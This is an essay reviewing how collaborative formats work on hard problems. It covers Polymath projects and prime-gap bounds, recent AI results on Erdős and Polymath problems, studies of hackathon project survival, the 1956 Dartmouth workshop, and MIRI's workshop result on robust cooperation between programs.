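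The study also scored each post for innovation, giving high scores to posts whose mathematical terms differed from those in earlier posts and resembled those in later ones. The most active members wrote more than their share of the innovative posts in Polymath1, 4 and 8, but in Polymath5 the occasional contributors did. All five projects led to published work, so these patterns can't explain why other projects failed.

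### Zhang, Polymath8 and Maynard

Mathematicians believe that infinitely many pairs of primes are only 2 apart, such as 17 and 19, but before 2013 nobody could prove this for a gap of any fixed size. In May 2013 Yitang Zhang, who had worked alone and published little for over a decade, proved that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 70,000,000 apart.

His proof uses patterns of *k* numbers, such as (0, 2, 6). A pattern is admissible if, for every prime *p*, at least one remainder never occurs when its members are divided by *p*. The pattern (0, 2, 4) fails because one of *n*, *n* + 2 and *n* + 4 is always a multiple of 3. Zhang proved that if *k* is large enough, then for any admissible pattern there are infinitely many *n* that give at least two primes when added to every member. The gap between those primes can't exceed the width of the pattern, so one can improve the bound by lowering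 *k* or finding a narrower pattern with the same *k*. Zhang used *k* = 3,500,000 and did not try to find the best value.

Other people began to lower the bound almost at once. Replacing one crude estimate brought it down to 63,374,611, and two further tweaks brought it to 59,470,640. The improvements came so quickly in the comments on one blog post that the participants later declared the post the start of Polymath8. According to *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project*, they soon formed a kind of production line. Three teams worked on how evenly the primes spread out among remainders, a fourth used their results to get a smaller *k*, and a fifth looked for the narrowest pattern of that size. For several weeks the record fell daily. After three months *k* stood at 632 and the bound at 4,680. The resulting research paper ran to 163 pages, but nobody had needed to understand all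 of it during the research.

James Maynard had worked on related problems as a graduate student. He read some of the project's posts but stayed out of it because he didn't want to compete. He later returned to an idea for changing the sieve (the part of the argument that picks out numbers likely to be prime), which he had dropped several months earlier, and saw how to get past the obstacle. The new sieve gave a bound of 600 without the estimates that had been the hardest part of Zhang's proof and of Polymath8's work. He also used it to prove for the first time that groups of three, four or any other number of primes occur infinitely often within a fixed distance. Maynard then joined the group, and in about eight months they brought the bound down to 246, largely by running his computations faster and on bigger machines.

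The work on prime gaps mostly fits the view that individuals have the ideas and groups refine them, but it doesn't establish it. Tao was independently arriving at a sieve similar to Maynard's while he led the project, and Maynard could learn from the group's posts. Also, nobody has counted the mathematicians who worked on prime gaps alone in those years and made no progress.

Polymath8 also took time from other work. Tao had been working on a project that he expected to take months or years, but he kept returning to the prime gaps because ten minutes' effort might set a new record, and he eventually shelved the project. Andrew Sutherland spent most of a summer on the narrow patterns. Philippe Michel, however, writes that without Polymath8 he and three colleagues would never have published one of their technical improvements, and would probably have forgotten it. A problem whose record improves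 every day may draw people away from harder ones, and any sprint that rewards quick progress carries this risk.

### What became of the sixteen projects

The Polymath wiki lists every project with its dates. Together with the published papers, it gives a rough success rate.

| Outcome | Projects |
| --- | --- |
| The group published its results | 1 (density Hales–Jewett), 4 (finding primes), 8 (prime gaps), 14 (norms on groups), 15 (de Bruijn–Newman constant) |
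| Others used its ideas in a published paper | 5 (Erdős discrepancy), 7 (hot spots) |
| Partial result, no paper listed | 12 (Rota's basis conjecture) |
| No result listed | 2, 3, 6, 9, 10, 11, 13 and 16 |

At least five of the 16 Polymath projects led to a paper by the group itself. The true figure is probably somewhat higher because the projects' wiki is out of date. One of the five, Polymath4, missed its goal of a faster method for finding primes and published a modest partial result. Polymath14 took only five days, from 16 to 21 December 2017.

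Polymath5 worked on Paul Erdős's conjecture that in every infinite sequence of +1s and −1s, the sum of the terms at positions *d*, 2*d*, …, *nd* can be made as far from zero as you like by choosing *d* and *n*. The group chose the problem through polls in January 2010, worked on it for much of that year, revived it briefly in 2012 and then stopped. Its most useful result was a way to reduce the question, roughly speaking, to multiplicative sequences, in which the term at position *mn* is the product of the terms at *m* and *n*. In such a sequence *f*, the sum *f*(*d*) + *f*(2*d*) + … + *f*(*nd*) equals *f*(*d*) times *f*(1) + *f*(2) + … + *f*(*n*). Since *f*(*d*) has size 1, the choice of *d* doesn't affect how far the sum is from zero.

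In September 2015 Uwe Stroinski suggested in a comment on Tao's blog that Tao's recent work on multiplicative functions might be connected to the Erdős discrepancy problem. Within weeks Tao had a proof, which combined a new theorem of his own with a reduction from the stalled Polymath5 project. Tao, Stroinski and the Polymath5 group share credit for the solution. Counting papers in 2013 would have missed the group's contribution, because none were linked to the project by then.

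Polymath11 was a clearer failure. Gowers started it in January 2016 to work on Frankl's union-closed conjecture. The conjecture says that if combining any two sets in a finite collection always gives another set in the collection, then some element belongs to at least half of the sets. The project ended after a year, and the wiki lists no paper. In 2022 Justin Gilmer, a mathematician then working at Google, proved on his own that some element belongs to at least 1% of the sets, which was the first bound that didn't shrink as the collection grew. Polymath12 faded differently. Its organizer wrote on the polymath blog that the main participants had other priorities, though he didn't think they were stuck. A week-long workshop away from home protects a project from such competing priorities.

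Pease and colleagues attribute the failed projects to the lack of a mathematical breakthrough, not to the format, but a format for attacking hard problems ought to make breakthroughs more likely, and there is little evidence in this record that Polymath did. Tao suspected early on that it would suit famous conjectures badly, because experts already know the dead ends. The projects on the Hirsch, hot spots, sunflower, Frankl and Rota conjectures support his view. Prime gaps were just as famous, but Zhang had made a breakthrough weeks earlier that left plenty of easy improvements. Polymath2 came closest to an open conceptual problem. It asked about "explicitly defined" spaces of a certain kind, so the group first had to decide what that phrase should mean. It made no progress, and neither did an attempt to relaunch it in 2010.

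### Twenty-two million small questions

In a Polymath project, somebody has to read every comment and fit it into the argument. Emmanuel Kowalski, who checked the first Polymath8 paper line by line, warned that a paper of this kind could contain serious errors without a leader as strong as Tao. In September 2024, Tao launched the Equational Theories Project, which used a computer to do the checking.

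The Equational Theories Project studied sets with a single operation, written ⋄, that combines any two elements into one. Such an operation may obey laws, such as *x* ⋄ *y* = *y* ⋄ *x*, and 4,694 laws use the operation at most four times. For every ordered pair of different laws, the participants asked whether the first implies the second, which makes 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions. Contributors submitted their answers as proofs in Lean, which a computer can check, so the project could accept answers even from strangers and programs. Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) report in *The Equational Theories Project* that the group had answered all the questions by 14 April 2025.

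About 37% of the implications are true. Only 10,657 of these needed a direct proof, and the rest followed logically. For example, if law A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. An implication is false if some example obeys the first law but not the second. Computers found most of these examples by searching small multiplication tables or simple formulas such as *x* ⋄ *y* = *ax* + *by*, but about two dozen cases needed delicate constructions. The hardest took several months and more than 4,000 lines of Lean. The group also asked which implications hold for finite sets, and left one of these questions unresolved, along with its mirror image.

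So even a task that splits into 22 million parts left a few hard problems that did not split. People with different skills could still help with those, and the paper has 34 authors. One of them, Pace Nielsen, had also worked on Polymath8, and worried then that his university wouldn't count the time towards tenure.

### AI and the lists of open problems

Open lists of problems have suited AI systems well. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began to collect Erdős's problems on a website, and in August 2025 he added a comment section. Strangers started to work together there, including Wouter van Doorn, who has a day job in customer service and discussed a proof with Tao. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how two friends in their early twenties, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, then gave batches of the problems to chatbots. Price would ask one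 chatbot for a proof, give it to a fresh copy to check, and repeat until the argument seemed to hold. Their first success, at Christmas 2025, was on a problem that Erdős had already resolved in 1977. By 4 January 2026 they had solved one for which nobody could find an earlier solution.

Companies followed in May, when a Google DeepMind team reported that its agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars per problem. If that means $300 for each problem attempted, the whole run cost about $106,000, or roughly $12,000 per solution. Later that month an OpenAI model used tools from algebraic number theory to disprove Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Gowers said he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* "without any hesitation". Human mathematicians substantially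 improved the result within weeks, and four of them used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture.

A challenge called First Proof came closest to the conditions of a workshop. In February 2026, mathematicians set ten research questions that were unlikely to have appeared in AI systems' training data and gave entrants a week to answer them. The systems solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*. Participants in AIM workshops don't expect to solve half of their problems in a week, but those problems are not chosen to be answerable in that time.

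AI has also improved on several Polymath results. Polymath8's bound of 246 stood for 12 years, until Julia Stadlmann, a former student of Maynard's, lowered it to 240 on 31 August 2026. She had worked on it for two years without AI. According to 梦晨 (2026), in *陶哲轩：假如AI早来20年，张益唐还在刷盘子*, she had a first proof months earlier and was trying to strengthen it when she heard that OpenAI was about to publish on the same problem. On 3 September Axiom Math, an AI company, announced a bound of 212, Anthropic 188 and OpenAI 186. The next day Romyar Sharifi, a mathematician at UCLA, posted *Prime gaps at most 182* (2026), which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had produced from his prompts.

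The statistician Weijie Su, who obtained the bound of 186 at OpenAI, started on 15 August. He told 韩 (2026), in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, that the model reached 188 fairly smoothly and that getting from there to 186 was the hardest part. He does not consider the result a big breakthrough, because it stays within the framework of Maynard and Tao. The proof in OpenAI's *Improved Short Gaps Between Primes* combines Stadlmann's estimates with those from the first phase of Polymath8. In 2014 the Polymath8 group had found it hard to use its first-phase estimates with Maynard's sieve to bound the smallest gap, and Maynard's work seemed to have made them unnecessary. The group had left them in public, fully written up, and they proved useful 12 years later.

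Other Polymath problems were solved in November. Polymath15 had proved that the de Bruijn–Newman constant is at most 0.22, and Brad Rodgers and Tao had shown that it is at least zero. The Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when the constant is at most zero, so the proof of the hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude makes it exactly zero. On 24 November, OpenAI released papers that disprove the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, the subject of Polymath3, and settle the sunflower conjecture, the subject of Polymath10. AIAIAI.FYI's news page, *Research*, cites Gil Kalai, who had led both projects, as its source for this.

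AI systems remove much of the case for gathering a crowd to work on well-posed problems. They can now easily find references, rule out bad approaches and suggest ideas, and they can try far more approaches than a group of 27. Anthropic describes an attempt on the Riemann hypothesis in which a research version of Claude tried 650 ideas and none worked. When a staff member asked it to try again, it ran about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half. By exploring fewer ideas in more depth, it obtained a new lower bound related to the zeta function, but it did not prove the hypothesis. This is a single case, but it suggests that trying many ideas doesn't replace persistence, even for machines. Tao described the early AI results as scattered successes in "a big sea of unreported failures", and 344 of DeepMind's 353 problems stayed unsolved in that run.

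Working in public has also become riskier. In 2009 a public record protected people's credit, because everyone could see who had posted an idea first. Now a company can take a partial result and complete it before its author does. Axiom's bound built on Stadlmann's paper and appeared three days after it. A mathematician with a promising half-finished idea now has more reason to keep it private or share it only in a closed meeting.

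The effect on collaboration is mixed. Noga Alon, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, has stopped trying to solve them, and Tao has stepped away from the website's community. Van Doorn used to struggle alone, and says people now write to ask if he wants to think about an idea with them. He credits AI with most of the ideas in his recent papers, and spends his time making the proofs simpler and more general. Tao and Damek Davis have set a similar task in their *Mathematics Distillation Challenge*, in which entrants try to compress the 22 million answers of the Equational Theories Project into a short, human-readable cheat sheet.

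## What happens to hackathon projects after the event

The Polymath threads let researchers follow 16 projects from beginning to end. Hackathon teams have left dated records of tens of thousands of projects, so hackathons provide the best evidence of how often people continue work they began at a short, intense event.

A hackathon usually opens with a theme or a list of challenges. People suggest ideas, form teams, build something and show it to judges at the end. *Can you feel the vibes?* (Gama, Calegario and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-day hackathon in Brazil. Students heard the rules at 9:00, formed teams at 9:45, had from 10:00 to 11:00 to choose an idea, and began presenting their programs at 16:00. Judges from industry then gave trophies to two of the nine teams.

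Teams normally keep their code in a repository on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The repository records the date, author and contents of each commit, or saved batch of changes. Researchers can therefore check years later whether anyone changed the code after the event without relying on participants' memories, whereas a week of discussion at a blackboard leaves no comparable record.

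Halmans, Paganini and colleagues (2026), in *HackRep*, collected 100,356 hackathon repositories from GitHub. They treated the first burst of commits in each one as the event, after checking on 30 repositories that this worked. By that measure, hackathons last 36 hours on average, with three contributors per project. Their classifier labeled only 449 of the projects, fewer than one in 200, as scientific, though it probably missed some. They also discarded 73,244 repositories that had no commits or no description, 42% of those remaining at that stage. A survival rate calculated from this collection will be too high because many of the emptiest projects are missing.

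### How quickly the work stops

McIntosh and Hardin (2021), in *Do Hackathon Projects Change the World?*, analyzed all 11,889 US projects with a GitHub repository from the 2018–19 season of the biggest student hackathon league. About 77% of all commits came within the first week and 85% within the first month. The average project had commits on only three dates. Six months after the event, 7% of projects, or about 830, had any activity. That figure includes projects with changes as small as a spelling correction, so fewer teams were still seriously developing their project in its original repository.

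*What Happens to All These Hackathon Projects?* (Nolte, Chounta and Herbsleb, 2020) looked at fewer projects in more detail. It covered 592 projects from 73 in-person hackathons held in April and May 2018 and listed on Devpost, a site where teams post their work. After the event, 35% of the projects had at least one further commit. By the sixth day 17% were still active, and after five months 3.55% were, or about 21 projects. (The paper's introduction gives the five-month figure as about 5%.) Yet 54% of the teams had written on Devpost that they planned to continue, mostly by adding features.

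Neither study has a comparison group, and programmers also abandon many projects they start at home. But the difference between what the teams planned and what they did is visible without a comparison group.

The same gap appeared among professionals. Pe-Than and Nolte followed five teams at Microsoft's company-wide hackathon in the summer of 2017. About 70% of the participants wanted to continue their project, and about as many wanted to keep working with their teammates. By November two of the five projects were set to continue, but without their original members, though one team leader was trying to stay involved. To continue, a project had to fit an existing product, meet a market need, get money and staff, and have someone promote it inside the company.

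### What predicts follow-through

Nolte and colleagues also tested which features of a team or project were associated with further work. The features associated with work in the first six days were all different from those associated with work in the months that followed.

For the first six days, three things mattered:

- Each additional technology that a project used raised the odds of continuing by 29%. (The odds are the chance that a project continues divided by the chance that it stops.)
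- Teams that had put code in the repository before the event had about twice the odds of continuing.
- Winning helped, and it helped more when prizes were scarce. By the paper's formula, winning the only prize among ten teams multiplied the odds by about 5.3, but winning one of five prizes among ten teams multiplied them by only 2.5.

A prize may encourage a team, or judges may simply pick the projects that the teams already thought worth finishing.

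None of the three predicted whether a project would last for months. The projects that lasted tended to have members who had different skills and already knew the technologies the project needed. Teams one standard deviation above average in diversity of skills stopped work at a rate about 20% lower, and teams one standard deviation above average in how well their skills matched the project stopped at a rate about 15% lower. Teams that planned to find users, raise money or start a company stopped at a rate 42% lower, but plans to finish the program or add features made no difference. Teams that made many commits in the first six days were more likely to stop later. Nolte and colleagues suspect that those teams were polishing a demonstration instead of looking for somewhere the project could continue.

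Team size, earlier hackathons together and individual hackathon experience predicted neither kind of follow-through. The result on earlier hackathons may not contradict the good record of AIM's SQuaREs, whose members choose their own partners, because the researchers could only see whether teammates had shared an earlier hackathon. Some teammates who hadn't may still have been friends or classmates for years.

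These predictors are weaker than they look. Nolte and colleagues tested the six-day model on 99 held-out projects, and it correctly predicted the outcome of 76% of them. Predicting that every project would stop would have been correct for 75%. The model identified only five of the 25 projects that continued. For the later months, Nolte and colleagues tested 18 factors on roughly 100 surviving projects, so one or two may have been statistically significant by chance.

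### Code that outlives the project

Parts of a project can remain in use after the project is abandoned. Imam Mahmoud, Dey and colleagues (2022), in *One-off events?*, searched for the code of 22,183 Devpost projects in World of Code, a database that covers a large share of the world's public code. They counted only identical versions of files as matches, so changing a single space in a file would prevent a match.

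Hackathon teams wrote only about 9% of their projects' code files during the event. Most of the rest came from existing packages and frameworks. About a third of the files written at the event later appeared in other projects, most of which were small. A project's code was more likely to be reused if more people worked on it, if it used more technologies, or if it had an open-source license that allowed copying.

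A third is far higher than the 4% to 7% of projects that stayed active, but it is hard to interpret. The method doesn't detect adapted code or the reuse of ideas. It also counts template files, such as the standard files that start a new project, which people copy without caring where they came from. Most of the 298 participants the researchers surveyed had done little to encourage others to use their code and didn't know whether anybody had used it. They were satisfied with their project but had little intention of continuing it.

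The nearest equivalent in mathematics is a lemma or estimate that someone uses after the original group has moved on, as OpenAI did with the first-phase estimates from Polymath8.

### What participants take home

In a review of McIntosh and Hardin's paper, Wilson (2021) pointed out that many people go to hackathons to make contacts and learn how programmers work together. Those gains don't appear in a repository, and he asked readers to send him studies of them. Nolte and colleagues add that a team may move its code elsewhere or use the project as inspiration for another one. They also found that the average participant listed only a quarter of the technologies that their team's project required, which suggests that many had come to try something new, a goal they could meet without continuing the project.

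The evidence for these benefits is mostly what people say as they leave:

- At *hackseq*, a three-day genomics hackathon in 2016, all 54 people who answered the survey wanted to attend another, according to the organizers' *hackseq* (2017).
- GitHub, which helps pay for student hackathons, reports that 70% of students met or worked with someone new and nearly 90% learned something from a peer.
- A larger survey, *Measuring the learning outcomes of datathons*, covered 467 people at three health-data events in 2018, but it too took place at the end of each event.

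At the end of a hackathon, participants can judge fairly well whether they enjoyed it, but not whether they will use what they learned or see their teammates again. In *Hackathons as Stepping Stones in Health Care Innovation*, organizers argue that the greatest value of a hackathon is that people meet and collaborate later. They measured this partly by the growth of their digital health community, which mailing lists or social media groups can track, although a mailing list can grow without anyone on it working together.

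In the data from Nolte and colleagues, most teams had members who had been to a hackathon before, but teammates had rarely attended one together. People who came back to hackathons usually did so with a different team, which is discouraging, though former teammates may have worked together somewhere else.

### Hackathons among scientists

Scientific hackathons seem more likely to produce lasting results, partly because participants often already maintain the software they work on. The first BioHackathons, in 2002 and 2003, brought together the developers of four toolkits for handling genetic sequences, each written in a different programming language. *Community-driven development for computational biology at Sprints, Hackathons and Codefests* reports that they agreed on common ways to represent sequences and store them in databases, so that the toolkits would work together. The first event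 also led to a published paper on one of the toolkits, BioPerl.

A week together is unusually well suited to writing a common standard. Any of the developers could have written one alone, but it would have been useless unless the others adopted it, and the others were at the event. Afterward, they returned to toolkits that needed the standard.

Later BioHackathons in Japan published their results in journals, starting in 2010. *Ten simple rules to run a successful BioHackathon* explains that the community started its own preprint server, BioHackrXiv, in 2020 because many journals wouldn't accept reports on unfinished work. Brainhack, a similar series in neuroscience, began to collect papers after its events. For the *2015 Brainhack Proceedings*, the editors invited participants in that year's three-day meetings to write up their work, and reviewers commented on the papers publicly on GitHub.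 *Brainhack Rome 2025*, written by the event's organizers, reports that all six projects from the four days led to promising results and new collaborations.

Six promising projects out of six is a much better rate than any repository study has found, but the Rome organizers were describing the projects soon after the event. Proceedings also leave out projects whose members wrote nothing. Histories like those for the Alexanderson Award, but covering every project over several years, would show how much better scientists do than students.

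Some organizers plan the follow-through in advance. *Hacktive Matter* (2025) describes a series of hackathons on data-driven science that each ended with a concrete goal for every person or group for the next two to three months. The organizers then held online meetings to help participants reach their goals. They say that participants also taught the methods to colleagues who had not attended. This follow-up addresses the usual cause of failure, but there was no comparison group without it, so the effect of the meetings is unknown.

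### Working against the clock

Hackathon participants have to coordinate with teammates they may have met that morning. *Minimal and Adaptive Coordination* (Lifshitz-Assaf, Lebovitz and Zalmanson, 2018; published in the *Academy of Management Journal* in 2021) studied 13 teams at two assistive technology hackathons. Each team had 72 hours to build a device for people with disabilities, a kind of product that companies usually spend weeks or months developing.

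Six of the 13 teams succeeded. According to a summary by NYU Stern, Lifshitz-Assaf's business school at the time, the teams that tried to fit all the usual steps of product development into three days failed. The successful teams skipped most of the planning, started building and adjusted to one another as they went. In *Embrace a Little Chaos When Innovating Under Pressure*, Lifshitz-Assaf advises other teams under time pressure to do the same.

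The explanation is plausible, because a detailed plan takes hours to make and, on an unfamiliar device, will probably be wrong by the first evening. But the researchers didn't assign teams to a way of working. A team with an easier device, or whose members understood one another quickly, could need less planning and also be more likely to finish. Thirteen teams are too few to rule this out.

Wu's *Iterative coordination and innovation* uses hackathons and laboratory work to examine what happens when people meet often to review their goals, as many software companies do every day. The meetings led to more valuable products whose parts fitted together better, but the products were less novel and the members specialized less. That is a fair trade if the aim is a good demonstration by Sunday, but it may be a bad one for a group that needs a new idea.

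### When AI writes the code

Since 2025, organizers have held "vibe coding" hackathons, where AI systems write most or all of the code from instructions in ordinary language. At the Brazilian event, 31 students used these tools, and 19 of the 27 who answered a survey thought their program mostly or completely worked. Two thirds said AI had freed up time, but 23 of the 27 reported that their team had considered five ideas or fewer, and about 40% agreed that they had worked on only one. Over three quarters thought their ideas were original, though the observers noticed that all the web applications looked much alike. Applications that look alike can still be based on original ideas, but the teams clearly settled on their ideas early.

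The organizers of a month-long online hackathon went further and banned participants from editing code by hand. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) report in *Code for All* that 229 people in 184 teams signed up and that judges received 40 valid projects, about one for every five teams. The average score was 81, including a few bonus points for early submission. The suggested working time ranged from 2 to 72 hours, so lack of time can't fully explain the dropouts. With a month and no fixed days, people can put a project off until the deadline has passed, though many may have signed up only for the talks.

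For *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026), Zhou, Serebrenik and Nolte interviewed four people from different teams at a 28-hour hackathon in September 2025. All four tried to check what the AI wrote, although no team had a rule about it. One normally asked for small pieces of code that were easy to review, but had to accept larger ones during the event. Another was working in an unfamiliar field and often couldn't judge whether the code was right. Four interviews are too few to tell how common these problems are. If they are common, whoever continues a project will first have to understand code that nobody on the team wrote.

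Only one of these events compared teams with and without AI. At a weekend hackathon in San Francisco in 2025, the organizers randomly split 37 teams into groups with and without AI, and three teams from each group reached the final, according to The Decoder's *"Man vs. Machine" hackathon split teams into human and AI-assisted*. A team with AI won. Six finalists are too few to detect anything but a very large difference, and AI tools have improved a lot since. Such comparisons are also becoming harder to run. METR (2026), a research group that tests AI systems and helped organize the event, had to redesign its own study of programmers because of severe selection effects.

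None of these researchers followed the projects for months afterwards. A working prototype now takes little effort to make, so it is weaker evidence that a team understood its problem or cares enough to continue.

### Prototypes and concepts

A hackathon team knows roughly what success looks like because its program has to run in front of the judges, but an open conceptual problem has no such test. The Brazilian students settled on an idea within an hour, while a group trying to define what it means for an AI system to have a goal could spend a week and be right to throw away its first answer. Organizers of AI safety hackathons have this problem whenever their judges must score a concept instead of a program.

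The finding about planning probably doesn't carry over to conceptual work. People building a device can skip a long discussion because they can see from the half-built device whether their parts fit. Two people working on a definition can use the same word in different senses for days without noticing, so they need to stop and compare meanings more often. The effects of prizes and of the number of technologies are tied to software, and the exact survival rates don't apply to researchers, who are paid to keep thinking about their subject.

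The gap between intentions and follow-through is more likely to carry over to research workshops, because its causes have little to do with software. Participants go home to other work, teammates live in different places and nobody is responsible for the next step. A show of hands at the end of a workshop is poor evidence that a collaboration will last. A better sign would be a person who already has a use for the result, as the developers of the biology toolkits did. Wu's finding on frequent meetings could also carry over, because discussion can lead a group to a safe choice whether or not it is building anything.

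Hackathon research offers little evidence about how good the ideas are. When Falk, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote *How Do Hackathons Foster Creativity?*, they knew of no earlier large-scale analysis of creativity in hackathon projects, and they tested whether language models could help experts rate the projects. Concepts are even harder to rate, but researchers could try tracing them, as they have traced reused code. If a workshop kept dated notes of the definitions it proposed, researchers could look for those definitions in later papers. They would have to recognize the same idea in different words, which exact file matching can't do.

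## Case histories of workshops on open conceptual problems

Participants and historians have traced ideas step by step from a few research workshops, though nobody has traced a definition from a hackathon into later papers. The oldest of these workshops is the 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization in Berkeley, held another in April 2013. These histories can't give a success rate, since people study Dartmouth because the field became important, and MIRI wrote about its April workshop because it went well. But MIRI also published a list of its workshops, so a rough count is possible there.

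### Dartmouth in the summer of 1956

In August 1955 four scientists asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for ten people to spend two months working on artificial intelligence. The four were John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth, Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) started from the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The four wanted to learn how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. They expected a significant advance on at least one of these if the right people worked together for a summer.

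Getting a machine to form concepts was an open conceptual problem, since nobody knew what would count as doing so. McCarthy still hoped to have a model of a thinking machine "fairly close to the stage of programming" before the summer began, according to Judith Hertog in Dartmouth's alumni magazine.

In May 1956 McCarthy expected six people to attend the whole Dartmouth workshop, three to come for four weeks and two to come for the first two weeks. Only McCarthy, Minsky and Ray Solomonoff, who worked on how a machine might make predictions, stayed for all eight weeks. About 20 people came at some point, many for a day or less. Trenchard More, another participant, took attendance for two weeks in July, and his lists show an average of 4.4 people a day. Grace Solomonoff reconstructed the summer from More's notes and her husband's in *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project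 in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*.

McCarthy wanted the group to share a project, and on 7 August, with ten days left, he asked people whether it could be chess. Minsky was strongly against it and wanted to work on geometry. Arthur Samuel thought checkers would work just as well. Rochester preferred problems from a probability textbook but would go along with chess if there was nothing better. They never agreed on a project. AIM's workshops settle such disagreements by splitting into groups, but this workshop had only four or five people a day, too few to split.

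McCarthy later gave two explanations. In *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), he blamed the timing. The foundation gave $7,500, half of what he remembered asking for, and sent it in December, when most people already had firm plans for the summer. In hindsight, he thought the organizers should have waited until 1957. In *The Dartmouth Workshop* (2006), he said the main reason was that participants had their own research agendas and "weren't much deflected from them". The replies about chess fit the second explanation better, because the people who came still wanted different things. Holding the workshop later would have brought more people, but they probably wouldn't have agreed any more than the original group did.

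### What came out of Dartmouth

The group wrote no joint report. McCarthy had hoped to present several papers from the summer at a symposium that September, but he missed a deadline. The group's only papers in the proceedings were one on nerve cells by Rochester and colleagues and one by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon on the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic. McCarthy called Newell and Simon "the stars of the show", though they stayed only a few days. They had worked on their program for months before they came, so little of it can be credited to the workshop.

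Some smaller ideas did spread at Dartmouth. Minsky suggested that a program for proving geometry theorems could save a lot of work by considering only statements that were true in a diagram. Rochester took the idea back to IBM, where a new recruit, Herbert Gelernter, had such a program working by 1959. McCarthy, who advised Gelernter, had also picked up the idea of storing information as lists from Newell and Simon, although he disliked their programming language. He suggested adding lists to Fortran, and the shortcomings of that version led him to start developing Lisp in 1958. Lisp was the main language of AI research for decades.

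The best-documented conceptual advance came from an exchange between McCarthy and Ray Solomonoff. McCarthy argued in a talk that solving any well-defined mathematical problem amounts to finding an input that makes a given machine produce a given output. Solomonoff asked him how to predict the next symbol in a long sequence that describes events in the world. McCarthy answered the next day that if you found a computer in an old house that had printed your whole sequence and was about to print one more symbol, you would bet that the symbol would be right.

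Many programs can print the same sequence but different next symbols, so the bet requires a way to weight the programs. Solomonoff's theory of algorithmic probability, published in 1964, gives a program that is ℓ bits long a weight of 2^−ℓ. The probability of a symbol is the total weight of the programs that print the sequence followed by that symbol, divided by the total weight of the programs that print the sequence followed by any symbol. A 10-bit program counts for 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one, which makes precise the old advice to prefer simple explanations.

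Solomonoff told the story of the old house in 1997, and memories that old are often unreliable. But in his notes from 23 July 1956 he wrote of McCarthy's idea, "This idea may, indeed, work," so the conversation almost certainly happened at the workshop. It helped that he was already working on the question. He had sent the organizers an outline about probability in March, and he wrote 175 pages on induction that summer. He published the full theory eight years later.

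Minsky said that Solomonoff's paper from that summer turned him from neural networks to programs that manipulate symbols. Historians usually credit Newell and Simon with the wider shift, but Grace Solomonoff argues that they have overlooked her husband's part in it. It isn't clear that the shift helped the field, since today's leading AI systems are neural networks. This may be a case of a workshop quickly spreading a mistaken preference.

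Participants in the 1956 Dartmouth workshop disagreed about its value from the start. Trenchard More listed many people there who had influenced him. Solomonoff wrote in his notebook that the project "wasn't very suggestive" and that he had learned how poor most thinking in the field was. McCarthy said there was "no real joint work": people already in AI mostly continued as before, and those who mainly worked on other problems didn't start on AI. He thought the workshop mattered mostly because it named the subject. When he and Minsky asked Jerry Wiesner of MIT for an AI laboratory in 1958, Wiesner was enthusiastic rather than puzzled. But McCarthy had chosen the name for the proposal, a year before the workshop. Circulating the proposal without holding the workshop might have had much of the same effect.

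### A result about cooperation

MIRI wanted a theory of how an ideal reasoning system should make decisions, especially when it reasons about itself or similar systems. MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, named research workshops as the organization's tactic in Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, the record of a meeting with a grantmaker. At the first workshop, in November 2012, four people spent a week on Alfred Tarski's theorem that a formal language rich enough for arithmetic can't define which of its own sentences are true. MIRI reported that they found a system can avoid many of the paradoxes by assigning probabilities to sentences instead.

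The result with the fullest history is the paper "Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma". In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the paper's version, each player submits a program, and the programs read each other's source code before choosing. One old solution is a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. It is fragile because two versions of this program written slightly differently will defect against each other.

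In a 2010 post on LessWrong, an online forum, Vladimir Slepnev proposed a better program, FairBot. FairBot looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. Two FairBots might seem likely to wait for each other forever, but they cooperate because of Löb's theorem. The theorem says that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. The argument goes like this:

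1. Suppose there is a proof that both programs cooperate.
2. Each program will find the proof and cooperate, so the statement is true.
3. The formal system can follow steps 1 and 2, so it can prove that if the statement is provable, it is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove that both programs cooperate. Both find this proof and cooperate.

No similar argument leads to defection, because a FairBot defects only when it finds no proof, and the system can't prove that the FairBot's search will fail.

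However, FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, when it would gain more by defecting. PrudentBot, the main program in the paper, avoids this by cooperating only if it can prove both that the opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. The second proof has to assume that ordinary arithmetic contains no contradictions, because otherwise PrudentBot couldn't show that FairBot will find no proof that the always-defecting program cooperates, and will therefore defect against it. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but not with a program that always cooperates, and no opponent can exploit it.

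### From forum posts to a paper

The following timeline comes from MIRI's *Robust Cooperation* (2014), which draws on interviews with many of the contributors, and from Patrick LaVictoire's announcement of the first draft.

| Stage | Date | Step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 2010 | Slepnev describes FairBot online |
| | December 2011 to February 2012 | Slepnev posts a formal model of a new decision theory, and Nisan Stiennon uses it to prove cooperation |
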